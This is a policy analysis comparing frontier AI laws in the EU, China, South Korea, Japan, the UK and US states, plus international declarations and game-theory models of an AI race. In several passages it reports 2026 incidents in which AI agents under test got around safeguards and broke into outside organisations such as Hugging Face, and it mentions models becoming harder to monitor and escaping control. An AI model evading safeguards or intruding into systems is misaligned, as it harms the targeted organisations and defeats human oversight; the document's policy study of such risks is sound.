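The United States regulates nuclear power through both licensing and liability. Reactor operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share larger losses among themselves, up to a legal cap of roughly $16 billion in total. Congress has kept the licensing requirement alongside these liability rules.

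Governments could similarly use both liability and licensing for frontier AI. Liability suits ordinary damage that a solvent company can repay. Licensing is best suited to holding a model already known to be capable of attacking real systems or helping to build a biological weapon, and to testing such a model without safeguards. Inspectors can check locks, network isolation and monitoring far more reliably than they can predict what millions of users will do. Such a licence would have applied to OpenAI's test in July. For releases, the evidence is weaker and delay does more harm. Governments could get most of the benefits of a release licence from a power to suspend a model on proof of danger, with published criteria and a judge available within days.

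## How do binding rules elsewhere differ from those in the United States?

The European Union has the only law in force that combines compulsory testing of frontier models with a power to withdraw them from the market. China screens public AI services before launch, mostly for forbidden content. South Korea has a safety law with very small fines, Japan has a law with no fines, and the United Kingdom has a strong testing institute but no law on frontier models.

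### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Most of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. Since 2 August 2025, these duties have applied to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

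*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the leading models. Unlike the US Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

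Under *Article 52* in the Commission's text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notification can be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* then requires the developer to do four things:

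- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

The first difference is that the EU requires frontier developers to evaluate their models, though they can run the tests themselves. No US law in force requires them to do so.

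### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, so most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their legal duties until a formal European standard replaces it. Other developers must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

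The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the following procedure.

1. The developer writes a safety framework with measurable tiers of risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy.
2. Before release, the developer tests the model and estimates its risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
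3. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds.
4. By the day of release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

In the EU, the developer decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, and no official has to agree before the model goes on sale. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim version. Both the EU and California let companies set their own limits, but an EU developer must justify those limits to a regulator that can test the model. California's officials have no such power.

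The Code generally requires developers to have independent outside evaluators assess a model before release, with exceptions for models similar to one already judged safe and for developers that cannot find anyone qualified. Its security rules require developers to defend against, at minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A large foreign intelligence service can do far more, so protection against state theft depends on which other attackers the developer decides to plan for.

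The incident rules are much broader than California's. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The theft of model weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt. The developer must also eventually supply a root cause analysis.

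The experts who chaired the drafting worried that the law would cover too many companies. They wrote the chapter for about five to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures of capability.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission could not punish breaches of these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has had four enforcement powers, set out in its text of the act.

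- Under *Article 91*, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model when that information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and request access that extends to source code.
- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request safeguards, or request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
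- Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Although Article 93 lets the Commission "request" these measures, a developer that refuses can be fined. The criteria for stopping a model are loose. The Commission can demand extra safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts. It can also offer commitments that the Commission makes binding, a formal version of the bargain that ended the American controls on Fable 5.

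So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks, but in March 2026 an official said that larger developers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed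 summaries of their training data.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

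By the end of November the Commission had announced no fine, recall or evaluation of a frontier model under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator that expects to negotiate first, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that it won't use them.

The EU may also lack the means to check what it receives. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three policy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission is setting up secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office.

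#### Does the act cover the July attack?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the intrusions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. They disagree because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

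On the other side, Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code requires precautions throughout a model's life. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats some internal uses as covered, such as those essential to providing a product or those that affect the rights of people in the EU. A hacking test doesn't fit those descriptions well. If the narrow reading prevails, the EU's rules would be weakest at the stage where the incidents of 2026 began.

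OpenAI reported its incident even though the act may not have required it to, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. If the act did require a report, the Code's five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, because OpenAI identified its own models' involvement on 20 July. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission of their incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI did so no more than about a day before its public disclosure.

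### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in 2023. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content, whatever the model's size. They exempt organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public.

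Article 17 of China's measures requires a security assessment and an official filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The provider tests its service and submits the results to the provincial office, which typically tests the model with its own questions. The national administration then decides whether to list the service, and it had listed 302 by the end of 2024. A company that fails this process normally cannot launch, so the filing works much like a release licence.

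TC260-003, a 2024 technical document, specified the tests. The provider must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The first group of risks includes subversion of state power and threats to national security. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

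A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for offensive or false statements, which each do limited damage, but it would be useless as a limit on working instructions for a biological weapon. The filing also comes too late to catch an accident inside the company.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is not binding. An amendment to the country's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither sets a test that a frontier developer must run before using a new model internally.

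### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, operators of very large AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and takes into account how advanced the system is and how gravely it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. When the act took effect, the ministry reportedly knew of no system that met all the conditions.

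The ministry can investigate a breach and order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The law therefore relies mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and relies entirely on their willingness to do so. It lets the government study harmful cases and issue guidance, but it contains no fines and no special duties for frontier models.

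The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. The country's testing institute, AISI, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It can learn a lot this way, as its results on GPT-6 Astra show, but it cannot demand access to a model or delay a release.

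The European Commission has the legal power to make a developer hand over a model but is still building the technical capacity to judge it, while the UK's AISI has the staff but not the legal power. The experts who drafted the EU Code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited AISI as an example of how to recruit, because it seeks out technical staff directly and pays well above normal government rates.

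### Two developers, four jurisdictions

Suppose two developers each had $600 million in revenue last year, and each sells a new model in all four places below. Developer A trained its model with 5×10^25 operations, and developer B trained its model with 3×10^26.

| | Developer A: 5×10^25 operations | Developer B: 3×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Five times the threshold: notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 30 times the threshold: the same duties |
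| California (SB 53) | Half the threshold: nothing | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Half the threshold: nothing | Safety framework, incident reports |
| South Korea | No duty under Article 32; general duties to tell users that they are dealing with AI | The same general duties; Article 32 as well if the system meets the other conditions |

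Only the EU treats A as a frontier developer, because the EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. When EU legislators chose 10^25 in 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about twice that figure. The Biden administration set its threshold at 10^26 to cover the next generation of models, and California and New York kept that number. Neither choice rests on evidence that danger begins at a particular amount of compute. If A trained its model later than B and used better methods, A's model could be more capable, but three of the four jurisdictions would still not treat A as a frontier developer.

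A could also lose its exemption in California without building a new model, because the state counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Slightly more than another 5×10^25 operations would bring A under the law. In the EU, A could try to leave the regime by showing that its model poses no systemic risk.

Revenue affects a company's duties only in the two American states. If both companies earned $400 million instead, B would have no duties in New York and would have to produce only a shorter transparency report and incident reports in California. Neither company's duties in the EU or South Korea would change.

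The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. In the EU, either company could be fined up to about $18 million, which is 3% of its revenue and close to the alternative limit of €15 million. B could be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York, and about $20,000 in South Korea. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU limit would rise to $1.5 billion, but the other limits would not change.

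### Which differences a common form could cure

| Difference | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A is covered only in the EU | Agreement on a threshold; no form can supply it |
| Protected interest | The EU covers manipulation and fundamental rights; California covers mass casualties and very large losses; China covers political content | A shared section on weapons, hacking and loss of control; the rest reflects different aims |
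| Timing | Two to 15 days in the EU, 72 hours in New York, usually 15 days in California | One form, sent by the earliest deadline |
| Recipient | The AI Office, two state offices, a Korean ministry | One filing that the first recipient passes on, if the law allows |
| Secrecy | California requires public frameworks; the EU requires public summaries only where they help to manage the risk | Common rules on confidential material, except for classified findings |
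| Penalty | From about $20,000 to 3% of worldwide turnover | Nothing simple; countries can share reports without equal fines |

A common form would help only when two laws cover the same event. If a thief copies B's model weights and nobody is hurt, B must tell the AI Office within five days, but it does not have to report the theft to California unless the state broadens its definition of an incident.

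Mutual recognition, under which one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or certificates as meeting its own rules, would at first work mostly in one direction. A Model Report written for the EU contains nearly everything California requires in a transparency report, but California's report could not replace the EU's because a developer can comply with SB 53 without running the tests the EU requires. SB 53 already lets state officials accept a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, but that provision does not cover foreign law.

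Even if governments agreed on common forms, some information would stay secret. The Code lets developers remove material from a Model Report when national security law requires it. If the NSA tests a model against its classified cyber benchmark, the developer may be unable to show the AI Office the result, even though the US and the EU are worried about the same ability. China's political tests are even harder to reconcile, because a Western regulator has no reason to accept a good score on them as evidence of safety, and Beijing has no reason to drop them.

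### Do EU rules spread through companies' own choices?

Supporters of the EU's approach often argue that American developers will follow it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect," in which a company that cannot cheaply make a separate product for Europe applies the European rule to all its customers.

Frontier models partly fit the theory. Training one is so expensive that no developer would build a separate model for Europe, and a test of the model's abilities is just as informative outside Europe. A company that has hired evaluators and written a risk assessment for the AI Office has little reason not to use that work elsewhere. The Code has also influenced people who help companies write their policies. A template for safety frameworks from METR (2025), the American evaluator, links to the Code and uses many of its headings.

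The resemblance doesn't prove that Europe caused the change. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, nearly two years before the Code appeared. In May 2024, 16 companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and others joined later. Because the Code's drafters took feedback from developers, much of the influence may have run from the companies to the EU.

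Companies can also treat Europe differently from the rest of the world. In 2024 Meta excluded individuals and companies based in the EU from its licence for the open Llama 3.2 models that process images. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had already signed the Code, dropped its promise to pause development. The Code forbids signatories to proceed when risks are unacceptable, but signatories decide which risks are acceptable, so it did little to stop Anthropic from changing its worldwide policy.

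Legislatures outside the EU have copied its rules selectively. South Korea adopted the EU's focus on high-risk uses but chose the American compute threshold, and California chose disclosure over mandatory testing.

On this evidence, EU rules probably influence what developers do outside the EU mainly through work done once for each model, such as testing and risk assessment. They have much less effect there on duties owed to a particular authority. For example, OpenAI filed a report in Brussels about the July attack, perhaps without having to, while California officials held that it did not owe them one.

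## What have states agreed so far?

No international agreement yet requires countries to make their frontier developers test models or report incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes these duties across the EU's 27 member states, but it is EU law rather than an international agreement. Governments elsewhere have signed a series of non-binding declarations and a human rights treaty with large exemptions. The declarations of autumn 2026 are more specific than earlier ones, but neither the US nor China has signed the two that cover frontier models in most detail.

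A treaty binds a state once the state ratifies it, usually with its parliament's approval. Even then, the state normally has to pass its own law before companies have any obligations. A declaration only records what governments intend, and a government that ignores one breaks no law. The verb still matters, because a failure to follow through is easier to spot when governments "commit to" something than when they "explore" it.

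### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The US, the UK and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It had not met that threshold by the end of 2025.

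A country that ratifies the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must give people who suffer harm a way to seek a remedy, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It must also report to the other parties on what it has done. The convention does not require any particular test for frontier models or set any fines.

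The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue over whether that exception covers a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Each state may apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". A country could therefore ratify the convention and still leave frontier developers largely to their own policies.

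### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together, but left each country to make its own policy. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called China's participation a "big success", according to the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

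Governments came closest to agreeing a common limit in Seoul in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. Companies made safety commitments at the same summit. Governments and companies expected the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, to define the thresholds, but it "went the other way", as TVC News put it. Its closing statement praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. China was among the 58 countries that signed, but the US and the UK did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

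More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It promoted voluntary initiatives and set no thresholds. The summits had added about 50 signatories in just over two years, but they no longer included the one project that might have produced a common limit.

### Questionnaires, joint tests and the UN panel

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a questionnaire in which developers explain how they follow the code. It asks how they identify risks, secure their models and organise their own oversight. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Because everyone answers the same questions, the answers are easier to compare than companies' safety frameworks.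 But answering is voluntary, and the OECD does not inspect developers to verify their answers. The National reports that about 50 countries, including the United Arab Emirates, have joined a Friends Group that supports the process.

National testing institutes can check some claims themselves. Britain and Canada agreed to link theirs in the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED). In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a wider network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the US but not China. Members have run the same tests on the same models to measure how much differences in method change the scores, which they need to know before one country can rely on another's results. Membership does not give an institute the right to test a developer's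 model, so each still depends on its national law or the developer's consent.

The UN has two new bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Neither covers military AI.

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the evidence each year but do not prescribe policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against.
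- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and nobody negotiates a binding text.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, said it was the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he called the panel's preliminary findings an important contribution and said the panel should work free of outside pressure. He said governments were basing decisions on "projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure". A respected panel could help, as climate scientists have done for climate negotiations, but it cannot respond to an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, neither the panel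 nor the Dialogue had the power to ask the company for documents.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

After the summer's intrusions, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. The document cites AI systems that had got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems, and makes three requests.

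The leaders first asked companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They did not mention a law, so a developer could make testing mandatory under its own policy and later rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The signatories in the EU already have a stronger rule in Article 55 of the AI Act, while the others would have to pass one.

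The clause also does not cover accidents during developers' own tests, like those that prompted the statement, and it does not specify what should happen after a bad result.

Second, the leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. "Shared reporting" could mean that governments pass reports to one another, or only that they use the same form. Passing them on would help more. OpenAI reported the July attack to Brussels, but countries outside the EU had no right to see that report. The leaders did not define a serious incident or set a deadline. Governments would also need to change confidentiality rules that stop officials from sharing what a company tells them.

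The last request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Members could explore the idea without founding an institution. "Enable" may also mean that the institution would only supply verification methods, and national inspectors would do the work.

Convening states would be new, because no existing agreement brings governments together when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. It would not give them the power to stop anyone. They would first have to agree on the thresholds that the Paris summit dropped. Then the country where a developer is based would have to tell the institution when a model crossed one, but most frontier developers are based in countries that did not sign.

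On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries rather than 20 but did not name a new one. Finland's president and prime minister both signed the original list, giving it 21 national signatures, so the higher figure may count Finland twice. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by then, and the statement remained open to other leaders.

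### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the Call for Control, it has companies among its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

#### Who signed

The official lists for the Paris declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies, and four research or civil-society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

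The Canadian page is probably an earlier version. Canada marked it as still "being updated", and its urgent priorities omit verification, which the Dutch text and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include. If so, the three extra states joined late.

But the nine states on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the French communiqué relayed by ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Whoever compiled the Dutch list may have copied the list of participants by mistake. Global News also names Japan as an endorser, so Japan's signature is likely. The evidence for Sierra Leone and the UK is thinner. Of the six undisputed signatories, all but France had already signed the Call for Control.

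*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris Call without signing it. BetaKit reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign it either. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord, but Microsoft had not.

#### What they promised

The Paris Call's most demanding sentence commits signatories to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. In France, those standards would come from the EU's AI Act. A country without a frontier AI law has no such standards to enforce, and the Paris Call sets no date for writing them.

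Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use, which the Call for Control neglected. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", so it would not reach a downloaded copy or a model that had escaped to somebody else's computers. The Paris Call is weaker than the Call for Control on outside evaluation. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could claim it already does enough.

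The signatories also want to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and early signs of grave harm. These categories are broader than California's and would cover the attack on Hugging Face. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing this information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments did commit to opening confidential channels for whistleblowers.

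The French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The easiest promise to check is a public repository of test results in a standard format, because anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies' results are missing.

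### The San Francisco Declaration

The US did sign a declaration that month on a different subject, the security of AI supply chains. On 15 November it joined Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK in signing the San Francisco Declaration. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership founded in December 2025 to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position as leverage, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

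The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes a definition that covers technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would confer "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". Frontier model weights seem to qualify. Better protection against theft would also help safety, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

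Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed working groups. One, on security and resilience, could take up model testing if its members wanted. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who convened the signing, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

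### The US–China dialogue

The US and China are home to most frontier developers, so even a modest agreement between them could matter more than a declaration by 20 other countries. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a security crisis. For example, if an American model escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation.

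The channel was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA, which cites Reuters. Senior officials contacted each other directly instead. Bessent said the two sides would use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that his wording varied within the interview, from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation". The second wording would allow AI to carry out smaller attacks without human involvement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's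 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That phrase is broader and commits China to less.

The Shenzhen understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had also stayed out of the US-led declaration on responsible military AI that 45 countries joined in 2023. But the Shenzhen understanding concerns armed forces, so it would not apply to a company testing a new model.

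The summit produced little on commercial models. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke out against global regulation of AI the same day. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

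### The agreements side by side

| Instrument | Signatories or members | What they undertake | Verification | Penalty | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study risks together | None | None | Both |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, by press count | Continue work on trust, safety and transparency | None | None | China only |
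| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Support voluntary initiatives | None | None | Both |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | G7; about 20 organisations in the first round | Developers answer a common questionnaire | Public can compare answers; no inspection | None | US only |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at launch | Compare and improve testing methods | Joint tests, where members have access | None | US only |
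| Council of Europe convention | Open to members and others; needs five ratifications | Assess and reduce risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight; reports to the other parties | No international fines | US signed; China did not |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members may take part in the Dialogue | Summarise evidence; discuss policy | None | None | China supports both; US voted against the panel's appointment |
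| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at publication | Ask for testing and shared incident reports; explore an institution | Proposed, not created | None | Neither |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states on every official list, nine on the Dutch one; nine or ten companies | Common evaluation framework, shutdown mechanisms, information sharing | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None | Neither |
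| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten countries at signing | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | Working groups proposed | None | US only |
| US–China dialogue, since September 2026 | Two countries | Warn each other of serious incidents | None announced | None | Both |

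## Why do states find it hard to agree on common rules?

A state that slows its own AI developers faces the disadvantages immediately, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, including rivals that did not slow down. Whether states can still agree depends largely on how much one of them could gain by racing ahead while the others hold back.

### Two games

Suppose two rival states each choose between racing and restraint, which means holding models back until they pass safety tests. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other faces the same numbers.

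| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing, first game | 3 | 2 |
| Racing, second game | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p*. In the first game, racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back should also hold back (2.8 for restraint, 2.7 for racing), but at 60% it should race (2.4 for restraint, 2.6 for racing). This is a trust dilemma, in which both states want the same outcome but can fail to reach it because they distrust each other.

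In the second game, racing pays 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

Only a penalty changes that. If a state that races expects to lose *F*, restraint is better when *F* > 2 − *p*. *F* must therefore exceed 1 if the states trust each other completely, and 1.5 if each thinks the other is as likely to race as to hold back. *F* is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows, so if inspectors would catch half of all violations, that loss must exceed 2 even under complete trust. A penalty also helps in the first game, where an expected loss of 0.5 lowers the trust required from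 two thirds to a half. Rivals who deal with each other for years can penalize a violation by retaliating later, without a formal fine.

### Which game do governments think they are in?

Much of the scholarship is about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every economically useful task. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this race is a trust dilemma, because states would race only if they expected a decisive military advantage, and AI powerful enough to give them one would also carry the highest risk of war or loss of control.

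The paper's worked example shows how a cautious government could still race. In it, the US believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. The US also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome the US considers just as bad. Racing therefore looks safer, but holding back would look safer if an agreement convinced the US that the chance of China building it was below 10%.

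Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that either game is possible. In their model, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how sure anyone is that superintelligence can be built, and how bad it would be to lose control of it. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

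If racing to develop AI carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a state sure of winning would get, on average, 85% of the value of a safe victory minus 15% of the harm of a catastrophe. Racing would be worse than getting nothing if the state considered a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory was good. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both stop without a treaty. If they consider it less bad, they may need to trust each other to stop, or both may race whatever they promise. In some cases the leader stops but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

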